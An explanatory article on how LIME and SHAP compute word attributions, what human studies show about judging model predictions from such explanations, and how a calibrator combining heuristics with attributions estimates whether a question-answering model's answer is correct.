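# Human judgement of model predictions and automated substitutes built from heuristics and attributions

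## Attributions, heuristics and what it means to judge a prediction

A machine-learning model that answers questions or classifies reviews usually returns an output without giving reasons for it. Someone who has to act on that output may want to know whether to trust it, and one way to decide is to look at which parts of the input influenced it most. Researchers have built tools that identify those parts, as well as programs that make the judgement in the person's place.

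Suppose a question-answering model receives a passage stating that the Aldermere bridge opened in 1904 and the Fenwick bridge opened in 1931. The question is "When did the Aldermere bridge open?" and the model answers 1931. A tool then scores each word of the question by how much it contributed to that answer. "When", "bridge" and "open" score high, and "Aldermere" scores close to zero. A person who sees these scores has good reason to distrust the answer before checking the passage, because only the name distinguishes the two bridges. If the model had answered 1904 with a high score for "Aldermere", the same person would probably have accepted the answer.

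An attribution is the number that the tool gives each word. For an image, the attributions highlight regions of the picture and are usually called a saliency map. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what a sound prediction should rest on, such as the person's rule that the names in a question should matter. An automated proxy is any program whose output is used in place of the person's judgement, whether or not it works the way the person does.

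Each passage in the SQuAD-Adv test set ends with a sentence that offers a false answer in much the same words as the question. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, used this set to test the proposal at the centre of this subject, a program that combines heuristics and attributions and is meant to "mimic the process that humans would use to judge a model's prediction". Much of the difficulty lies in keeping the question of whether such a program agrees with people separate from the question of whether it is useful.

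### How LIME and SHAP compute attributions

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known attribution tool. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It hides some words of the input, queries the model on the rest, and repeats this with other words hidden. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results and reads off the weights.

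In symbols, let z be a list of ones and zeros, one per word, with 1 for a visible word and 0 for a hidden one. Let f(z) be the model's output on the input with those words hidden. LIME looks for a linear model

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The fitted φᵢ is the attribution of word i. The weight π(z) shrinks as more words are removed, so the fit is best close to the original input. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. In LIME, it limits how many words can have a nonzero φᵢ, because readers cannot take in an explanation with hundreds of entries.

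Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the review "not bad film" and outputs f, the probability that the review is positive. The outputs below are invented. The LIME column uses a weight that is divided by four for each hidden word.

| Words left visible | Model's output | LIME weight | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | 0.80 | 1 | infinite |
| not, bad | 0.80 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| not, film | 0.40 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
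| bad, film | 0.10 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| not | 0.40 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| bad | 0.10 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| film | 0.50 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| none | 0.50 | 1/64 | infinite |

With no penalty term, the LIME fit gives "not" an attribution of 0.54, "bad" 0.24 and "film" 0, with a constant φ₀ of −0.01. The linear model predicts 0.77 for the full review, close to the original model's output of 0.80, but −0.01 for the empty review, where the original model's output is 0.50. This is by design, since the explanation is local and may be badly off far from the original input.

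SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the same kind of linear model with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from properties that an attribution ought to have. The attributions, plus the constant, should add up exactly to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the input should get nothing. And if a model changes so that a word contributes more, or no less, whatever the other words are, its attribution should not fall. Exactly one set of attributions satisfies all of this, and it is a quantity from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value:

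φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of words, and S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i. The formula gives the average change made by revealing word i when the words are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order.

In "not bad film", the word "film" never changes the output, so only the order of "not" and "bad" matters. Revealing "not" before "bad" moves the output from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. Revealing it after "bad" moves the output from 0.10 to 0.80, a change of +0.70. The attribution of "not" is the average of these changes, 0.30. For "bad" the two changes are −0.40 and +0.40, so its attribution is zero. The total, 0.50 + 0.30 + 0 + 0, is the model's output of 0.80.

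Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns these same values if π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)], where |z| is the number of visible words out of M and C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. The last column of the table follows this formula. The weight is infinite when all or none of the words are visible, which forces the linear model to match the real one on those two inputs. In LIME itself, the designer chooses the weights by judgement, and the attributions need not add up, as the gap between 0.77 and 0.80 illustrates.

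So the same eight queries yield two different accounts of one prediction. According to LIME, "bad" helped, while according to SHAP it did nothing, although hiding it halves the output. Both calculations are correct, but the two words act together, and one number per word cannot express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They add that some behaviour cannot be explained this way however good the fit, such as a classifier labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro", since no single patch of the picture carries the tone.

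Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they had trained to use at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This was a favourable test, because the classifiers were simple enough to understand without an explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions that fitting a LIME explanation involves its own sources of uncertainty. A person or program judging a prediction from attributions can therefore go wrong because of an error in either the model or the explanation.

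### What a heuristic adds

An attribution describes what the model relied on, but judging what it should have relied on takes outside knowledge. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who knows what "Christianity" and "atheism" mean can see that this pattern will not carry over to other texts, but the model's weights do not contain that knowledge.

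*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses causal diagrams to show formally what a person can learn from an explanation derived from the model alone. Without assumptions about the person's intuitions, such an explanation can improve their understanding of how the model behaves, but not of what the right answer is or when the model is wrong. This is a strong reason to include heuristics as well as attributions in a proxy, at least if the proxy is meant to catch errors.

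The heuristics are not guaranteed to be good. Chen and colleagues note that intuitions may be invalid, and their own example, that older defendants tend not to reoffend, is the sort of rule that holds on average but misleads in particular cases. The rule about names in the bridge question also has exceptions, since a model could have ignored "Aldermere" and still answered correctly if the passage had mentioned only one bridge.

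In forward simulation, a person receives an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts what the model will output. The person doesn't need a view about the right answer. Someone who sees that the model ignores "Aldermere" might well predict 1931 and score a point, even while knowing that the bridge opened in 1904.

### Who does the judging, and on what task

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts several evaluation tasks, including forward simulation, into three levels. In the most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, real users do the work the system is meant to support. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanations, and the researcher measures whether their diagnoses improve. This is expensive and slow, but it tests the system on its intended purpose.

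Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants, who can be laypeople, but gives them a simplified version of the real task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The hope is that the simpler task preserves the essence of the real one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model or the property, but they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

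Most of the field has probably not met the condition. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those included a human study of some form (0.7% of the total). A keyword search will miss studies described in other words, and not every paper needed its own study. But even if the true figure were several times higher, experiments with people would still be rare.

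An automated proxy for human judgement is hard to classify in this scheme. It runs without human participants, which makes it a functionally-grounded method, but it is meant to provide the results that human studies would have provided. The evidence that it can do so comes from an earlier comparison with people, so the first question is what was compared.

### Three targets for a proxy

A proxy can target the correctness of the prediction, the model's output, or the verdict a person would have given. Chen and colleagues write Y for the true answer, Ŷ for the model's output and Z for whether the two differ, and add a superscript H for a person's estimate of each. In this notation, correctness is Z, the target of forward simulation is Ŷ, and a person's verdict on whether the model erred is Z^H. Unlike Y, Ŷ and Z, Z^H exists only in a person's mind, so the only way to measure it is to ask them.

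The following invented example has four yes-or-no questions. The proxy first predicts the model's answer without access to it, then receives the answer and returns a verdict.

| Question | True answer | Model's answer | Person's verdict | Proxy's guess at the model's answer | Proxy's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | trust | yes | trust |
| 2 | no | yes | trust | yes | reject |
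| 3 | yes | no | trust | yes | reject |
| 4 | no | no | reject | yes | trust |

The proxy judges correctness accurately in all four cases, trusting the two right answers and rejecting the two wrong ones. It guesses the model's answer correctly in two of the four, no better than coin tosses would do on average. It agrees with the person in one case. A second proxy that copied the person would agree with them in all four cases but judge correctness accurately in only one.

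The same arithmetic applies to less extreme cases. Suppose a proxy judges 80% of predictions correctly and a person judges 60% correctly. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which can happen on 40% to 80% of the predictions, depending on how their mistakes overlap. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a proxy judges as people do.

Ye and Durrett propose a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether another model's prediction is correct. They trained and scored it on whether those predictions were correct, without using people's verdicts. Its design follows an idea of how people judge predictions, but a good score is evidence only that it can predict correctness. Showing that it judges predictions as people do would require a separate test.

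### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

Researchers can measure a proxy's agreement with people in two ways. Item-level agreement is how often the proxy and a person give the same verdict on the same prediction. Ranking agreement is how closely they match in ordering explanation methods or models, even if they disagree on individual predictions. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular prediction needs item-level agreement. Ranking agreement is often enough for a developer choosing between LIME and SHAP for a product.

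When one verdict is common, raw item-level agreement overstates how well a proxy matches a person's judgements. If the person and the proxy each trust 90% of predictions independently, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's κ, which would be zero in this example, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance.

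For rankings the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Rank the methods once by the people's scores and once by the proxy's, and let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. With n methods and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A Spearman's ρ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they show no tendency to agree or disagree. If people rank five methods 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the proxy ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. ρ is less reliable when few methods are compared. Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so a proxy that ranked them at random would have a one in six chance of reaching a ρ of 1.

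A proxy can rank methods correctly even when its scores are far off. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The order holds as long as the difference between the proxy's two errors is smaller than the gap between the people's two scores. Suppose people give two methods average ratings of 3.0 and 3.4. A proxy that overrates them by 1.0 and 0.9 gives 4.0 and 4.3, and the order holds. If it overrates them by 1.0 and 0.5, it gives 4.0 and 3.9, and the order flips. A proxy is therefore most likely to misrank methods whose human ratings are close, which is also where a researcher would most like help.

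The same tolerance can hide a serious fault. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, uses an automated judge to grade answers. According to its documentation, a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can still correlate highly with human graders, even when its scores are far from theirs. If the judge marked every answer two points lower than the human graders did, ρ would be 1, but answers that they had only just passed would fail. The benchmark therefore also reports κ for the pass-or-fail decision.

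*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that agreement on individual judgements and agreement on rankings can differ widely in real data, though its judges compared chatbots, not explanations. Five language models re-judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed poorly with the individual votes (κ = 0.27), but its ranking of the nine chatbots matched the users' almost exactly (ρ = 0.97). GPT-6 Luna had low agreement on both (κ = 0.05, ρ = 0.22).

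A judge's random disagreements with voters tend to cancel across a hundred comparisons of two systems, but a consistent bias does not, and Luna strongly favoured one company's systems. Some of the low κ also comes from the votes, since only one user voted on each pair. Han and Kim warn that with nine systems, the rank correlation alone cannot separate random from systematic disagreement. A low κ therefore does not establish whether a proxy's ranking is right or wrong, and anyone who wants to rely on that ranking has to check it against people's rankings.

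## How people judge predictions from attributions, and how well

To study how people use attributions, researchers may ask participants to predict a model's output, judge whether the model is fit for use, or make their own decision with the model's advice on screen.

### Predicting the model's answers and mistakes

Visual question answering (VQA) models answer questions about photographs. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations make such a model easier to predict, using 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different photographs. Some guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer, a task called forward simulation. During the first 50 photographs, some workers learned after every guess what the model had done.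 The researchers then tested everyone on the other 50 without feedback.

Workers who had received no feedback predicted the model's successes and failures with 62.7% accuracy, little better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always guessing "correct". Feedback raised this by 13.1 percentage points, and raised their accuracy at predicting the model's exact answers from 21.3% to 51.1%. Among other things, workers learned the model's habits. For example, it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and it was bad at detailed counting.

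Some workers also saw an explanation: a map of the regions and words the model attended to, a saliency map from a method called Grad-CAM, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. None of these made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the task themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

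The maps may still have contained useful information. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.1% accuracy, while one given the question and general image features reached 65%. The comparison with people is unfair, because the networks learned from about 81,000 examples and each worker from 50, according to *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper on the same model. But it suggests that a program might find information in attributions that people miss.

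In forward simulation, an explanation of the prediction participants have to guess can give the answer away. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the output of its linear model, which is usually close to the real model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore explained only examples that were not in the test. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted its output on the same new inputs again. Any gain between the two rounds should come from the explanations.

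Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual test. Participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. In both tests, the researchers balanced the inputs so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with movie reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative, and with tables of personal data, from which it predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

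- LIME.
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction when it applies.
- A prototype method, which shows a similar known case.
- A decision-boundary method, which shows edits that would flip the prediction.
- A composite of the other four.

Only two results across 2,166 responses were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the tables (95% confidence interval ±8.8), but by only 1.0 point on the reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (±8.6). Both results deserve some caution because Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in twenty would be significant by chance if no explanation helped. But the intervals are so wide that the study could easily have missed a useful gain from the other methods.

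### Belief bias

If a model is usually right, a participant can do well at forward simulation by ignoring the explanation and answering the question themselves. A related habit is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. The premise that no animals can fly implies both that no birds can fly and that no cats can fly, but people more often reject the argument about birds.

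González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, looked for this bias in reading comprehension. They used an ordinary question-answering model, which was right on about 75% of the questions, and a deliberately odd one that had learned to select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The odd model would answer "bridge" to the question "Who built the bridge?" The study had 123 online workers mark the words they expected a model to choose and then showed them its real choice before they moved on.

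Some workers also saw the ten words with the highest attributions highlighted. The attributions came from either plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each word's numerical representation changes slightly, or integrated gradients, which add up such changes along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The table gives the share of workers' answers that matched the model's answer and the share that matched the true answer, leaving out each worker's first 15 questions, which were treated as practice.

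| Model | Highlights | Match with the model's answer | Match with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 45% | 46% |
| Ordinary | plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Ordinary | integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Odd | none | 16% | 48% |
| Odd | plain gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Odd | integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |

Without highlights, workers gave the true answer three times as often as the odd model's answer, even though they had seen the model's answer after every question. Highlights largely corrected this. Integrated gradients did better on the ordinary model, but plain gradients did better on the odd one. A researcher who tested only the ordinary model would have recommended integrated gradients and could not have told whether workers were predicting the model or just answering the questions.

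The highlights may also have given the answer away, a problem Hase and Bansal designed their test to avoid. González and colleagues object to that design because participants would need to study far more than a few examples before they could predict a model without explanations, and would otherwise fall back on their own beliefs. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported struggling to remember what they had learned. So the gains in the table may overstate how well people understood the models, and Hase and Bansal's small gains may understate it.

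González and colleagues repeated the test with misleading sentences in the passages, as in the set that Ye and Durrett used for their calibrator. The share of workers' answers that matched the ordinary model's fell to 52% with integrated gradients and 49% with plain gradients, and the plain-gradient result was not significantly better than the result without highlights. With plain gradients, 60% of the workers' answers were correct. Passages like these are a natural place to test whether an automated proxy can catch a model's errors, but people also find the model hard to predict on them.

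### Deciding whether a model is fit for use

People may be able to choose between two models without predicting individual outputs. González and colleagues showed 48 workers the highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better. When one of the two was the odd model, workers chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When both were ordinary models but one scored about 20 points lower on the test, workers were right 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52%, about chance, with integrated gradients. In half of their comments on these integrated-gradients highlights, workers complained that the words were irrelevant.

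A harder task is to notice a fault in a single model without knowing that there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which an irrelevant cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) always appeared with one class. They treated a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class.

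They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible irrelevant cues and the other did not. Participants saw one of four displays:

- Saliency maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.
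- Scores from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user chooses to test.
- The training images with the most influence on the prediction.
- The predictions alone.

The median ratings were as follows.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
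| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know what to look for. But saliency maps lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a systematic review of saliency map studies, Müller (2024) counts this as evidence that the maps help people detect bias. Both readings are reasonable, since a rating of 3 might lead someone to investigate further but is far from a decision to reject the model.

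More surprisingly, the warning made no difference to people who saw saliency maps. The maps may partly explain this. Adebayo and colleagues gave sound models pictures that contained the tag and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a measure of visual similarity where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0, the maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81. They often highlighted the tag even though the model did not rely on it. A person or program applying the sensible rule that a hospital tag should not affect a diagnosis would therefore reject some sound models.

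### Taking or rejecting a model's advice

People usually look at a model's prediction because they have a decision to make. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 participants decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools. Most participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either a highlighted part of the review or a short written argument for an LSAT answer. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, because if the model were much better, people would do best by simply agreeing with it.

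On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlights for the predicted class reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations for the model's answer led people to accept more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a change that the averages don't show. On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on these reviews, and so learned to rely on it less.

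A little arithmetic shows how overall accuracy can conceal a large increase in misplaced trust. Suppose a model is right on 84% of yes-or-no questions, and an explanation raises people's acceptance of right advice by *a* points and of wrong advice by *b* points. Their accuracy then changes by

0.84*a* − 0.16*b*

If *a* is 2, the two effects cancel when *b* is 10.5. People would then accept wrong advice far more often, with no change in their average score. That is a serious loss for someone who relies on human oversight to catch the model's errors.

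Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the evidence for both possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the model helps only if the person then finds the right answer. Some of the model's mistakes also came with high confidence, and the display gave people no reason to doubt those.

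### What reasoning people use

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) asked participants to think aloud while they used a model's predictions. It identifies three kinds of intuition: about the right outcome, about the features that should matter, and about the limitations of AI. Feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and increased overreliance on the model. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and the model together do better than either alone. Researchers have since replicated the study with language models.

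Of these intuitions, the one about features is most like the rule that the names in a question should matter. People can accept or reject a prediction without looking at the attributions if they are confident of the right outcome, or if they know from experience that the model is bad at counting, as some of the VQA workers did.

When people do use intuitions about features, they may infer too much from them. Müller reports that people tend to assume a model is right when a saliency map highlights an informative part of the image. But a model can use that part of the image and still be wrong. In one study Müller reviews, a model often confused two similar fox species, and saliency maps did not help people learn to predict which one it would choose. The maps probably looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong.

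Bansal and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the model, and analysed 409 of their written answers. A quarter had decided on an answer first and then checked the model's, and 22% had mostly ignored the model. Among those who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the model's reasoning, while 9% had used the highlights to read faster. One participant who did check wrote that the model "focuses on the wrong points at times" and that this had made them cautious. That is close to how a person might reason about the bridge question, but it seems to be rare.

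Ye and Durrett's calibrator uses attributions more systematically, adding them up over words of the same type, such as all the names in a question. There is little evidence that people do anything like this. The closest case is a review in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test that read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The model classified it as positive. LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23 and gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights that, with the constant, added up to 1.04. The edited version kept "funny" and "moment" and replaced "sucks" with "bothers".

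Anyone who added up the weights would expect the prediction to stay positive, as it did. Five of six responses were correct after participants saw LIME or prototype explanations, compared with three of six before. However, Hase and Bansal, not the participants, explained how LIME's weights lead to the answer, and some of the six responses came from people who had seen a prototype instead. Participants could also have answered correctly without arithmetic, by noticing that the important words had not changed.

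Self-reports cannot show whether people add up attributions by type or only look at the most prominent word, since people may not know or mention everything that influences them. A direct test would move some of the attribution from the names to other words while leaving the question and the model's answer the same. People's verdicts should follow the totals if they add up attributions, but should change only when the most prominent word does if they only look at that word.

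### Why human judgement is not a single standard

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that people may prefer one explanation but make better decisions with another. They also found that results from simplified tasks, such as guessing the model's output, can mislead about how well people will decide with the model's help. This is why Bansal and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's final decisions.

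Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that participants predicted a model's output better when they rated its explanations higher. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On the tables, the composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 53% of participants found highlights useful on the beer reviews when a researcher had chosen them, compared with 38% when LIME had, but the researcher's highlights did not lead to significantly better decisions. A proxy trained on such ratings could predict which explanations people would like and still predict poorly which would help them.

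The wider literature on saliency maps is just as mixed. Müller's review covers 68 studies, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit, 30% found a harmful effect and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. They don't measure the size of the effects, and Müller included small studies and studies without statistical tests. The search ended in February 2024 and covered only work on images, not text.

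Müller's most useful finding is probably that the benefits of saliency maps depend on the task. The maps helped more often when people had to judge the model than when they had to classify the image themselves. They helped people judge the model mainly when it was wrong, since they could reveal that it was relying on an odd part of the image. They helped people classify the image mainly when the model was right, since they could direct people to the relevant part. In one study that Müller describes, saliency maps led even medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

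Human studies can be inexpensive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues paid each worker about $3.44 on average, or roughly $960 for 28,000 responses. Bansal and colleagues paid an average of $3.35 for a 13-minute session on reviews and $6.30 for 16 minutes on the LSAT. Recruitment can be a bigger obstacle than cost. The VQA workers could take part only once, because what they learned about the model would have affected a second session, and only 35% of those who signed up for the LSAT task passed the screening and finished it. A proxy would therefore save time as well as money, especially for developers comparing many versions of a model.

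People also differ in how they judge predictions. *It Takes Two to Tango* mentions that a VQA researcher predicted the model's failures with 80% accuracy, while a researcher from another area of computer vision managed 60%. This is only one person of each kind, but the gap is larger than the average gain from feedback. In Bansal and colleagues' study, some participants trusted the model only when its confidence was above their own threshold, which ranged from 65% to nearly 100%.

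Such differences limit how well any proxy can agree with people on single items. In another of Hase and Bansal's examples, an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", along with two other words, and flipped the model's prediction from positive to negative. After participants saw explanations, seven of their 13 responses were correct and six were not, perhaps partly because they had seen different kinds of explanation. A proxy that gives one answer can match at most seven of these responses, or 54%. Two responses picked at random would match 46% of the time, so a proxy that gave the majority answer would agree with people more often than they agree with each other. An agreement rate of 54% would be close to the best possible on items like this one, but very poor on items where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

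## A classifier that combines heuristics with attributions

Ye and Durrett designed their calibrator for the following situation. A company pays for access to a question-answering model but cannot see or change its internals. The model makes more mistakes on the company's questions than on questions like those it was trained on. The company can't correct these mistakes, but it can withhold the answers that are likely to be wrong.

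Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, had already built a simpler calibrator for the same purpose. Its seven inputs were the model's probabilities for its five most likely answers and the lengths of the passage and the chosen answer. The model had learned from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and they tested the system on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from an unfamiliar source. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers to withhold. If 80% of the answers it gave had to be right, the system could answer 48.2% of all questions using the model's confidence and 56.1% using the calibrator. With perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, it could have answered 74.9%.

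A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Ye and Durrett's calibrator adds information about which words an answer depended on, which none of the seven numbers provides.

### How the calibrator works

The program first computes attributions with LIME or SHAP, using 2,048 masked copies of each question and its passage. An input of n words has 2ⁿ possible masked copies, so the program can only try a sample of them for a whole passage.

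Next, the program tags every word with human-readable properties. One is the word's segment (question, passage or answer). Another is its part of speech, such as proper noun or verb, for which an off-the-shelf tagger supplies 25 tags. The program also combines the two into properties such as "proper noun in the question". The three segments and 3 × 25 combinations make 78 properties. For tasks that compare two sentences, a further tag records whether the word appears in both.

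The program then adds up the attributions of all words that share a property. In symbols, the total for property v is

F(v, x, φ) = Σᵢ φᵢ · 1[word i of x has property v]

where x is the input, φᵢ is the attribution of word i, and the bracketed term is 1 if the word has the property and 0 if it does not.

These 78 totals go into a random forest, together with 78 numbers that describe the same properties without attributions and the seven numbers from Kamath and colleagues. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here usually about 300. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, such as whether a total exceeds some threshold, and then predicts whether the model's answer is correct. The forest learns its thresholds from 500 questions of the new kind, each labelled with whether the model answered it correctly. The average of the trees' predictions replaces the model's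 own confidence, and the system withholds the answers with the lowest scores.

The designer's heuristics enter the classifier only as a list of categories. The forest learns from the labels which totals tend to accompany right answers, so whether it treats attribution to names as a good or bad sign depends on the data.

### Two worked questions

Two invented examples show how the totals can separate a right answer from a wrong one. In both, the passage ends with a sentence that contains a false answer.

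- The question is "When did the Aldermere bridge open?" and the passage reads "The Aldermere bridge opened in 1904. The Fenwick bridge opened in 1931." The model answers 1904, which is right.
- The question is "Who designed the Corran Point lighthouse?" and the passage reads "Mary Holt designed the Corran Point lighthouse. Peter Vance designed the Elsdon lighthouse." The model answers Peter Vance, which is wrong.

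| Property | Bridge | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns in the question | Aldermere 0.34 | Corran 0.03 + Point 0.01 = 0.04 |
| "Wh-" words in the question | When 0.12 | Who 0.13 |
| Common nouns in the question | bridge 0.09 | lighthouse 0.07 |
| Verbs in the question | did 0.01 + open 0.06 = 0.07 | designed 0.08 |
| All words in the question | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Verbs in the passage | opened 0.05 + opened 0.02 = 0.07 | designed 0.09 + designed 0.31 = 0.40 |

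The answer about the bridge depends mainly on the name in the question, and the answer about the lighthouse mainly on the verbs in the passage. A tree could separate them by testing whether the attributions to proper nouns in the question total more than 0.2. It could also test whether the attributions to verbs in the passage total more than 0.3, because a model that matches "designed" with "designed" without using the name may choose either sentence.

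The totals lose some information. A total of zero can mean either that no name mattered or that one name counted for the answer and another counted equally against it. If a question contains two names, the total doesn't show which one the answer depended on.

### What the attributions add

To test whether the attributions helped, Ye and Durrett compared the calibrator with three simpler methods. One used only the model's confidence, and another used the seven numbers from Kamath and colleagues. The third, BowProp, used those seven numbers and the 78 properties without attributions. Its inputs included the number of names in a question, for example, but not how much they contributed to the answer. In the worked examples, such counts would give BowProp little information, since each passage has two verbs and each question has one or two proper nouns.

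The comparison with BowProp is the most informative of the three, because any improvement over BowProp has to come from the attributions. If the full calibrator had beaten only the model's confidence, the improvement might have come from learning that some kinds of question are hard.

Ye and Durrett measured the calibrator's accuracy, which is the share of predictions it correctly judged to be right or wrong. They also measured the area under the coverage-F1 curve, which depends on how well the calibrator ranked the answers.

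F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the true one. It is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the fraction of words in the model's answer that are also in the true answer, and the fraction of words in the true answer that are also in the model's. If the true answer is "Mary Holt" and the model's answer is "architect Mary Holt", the fractions are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 80 out of 100.

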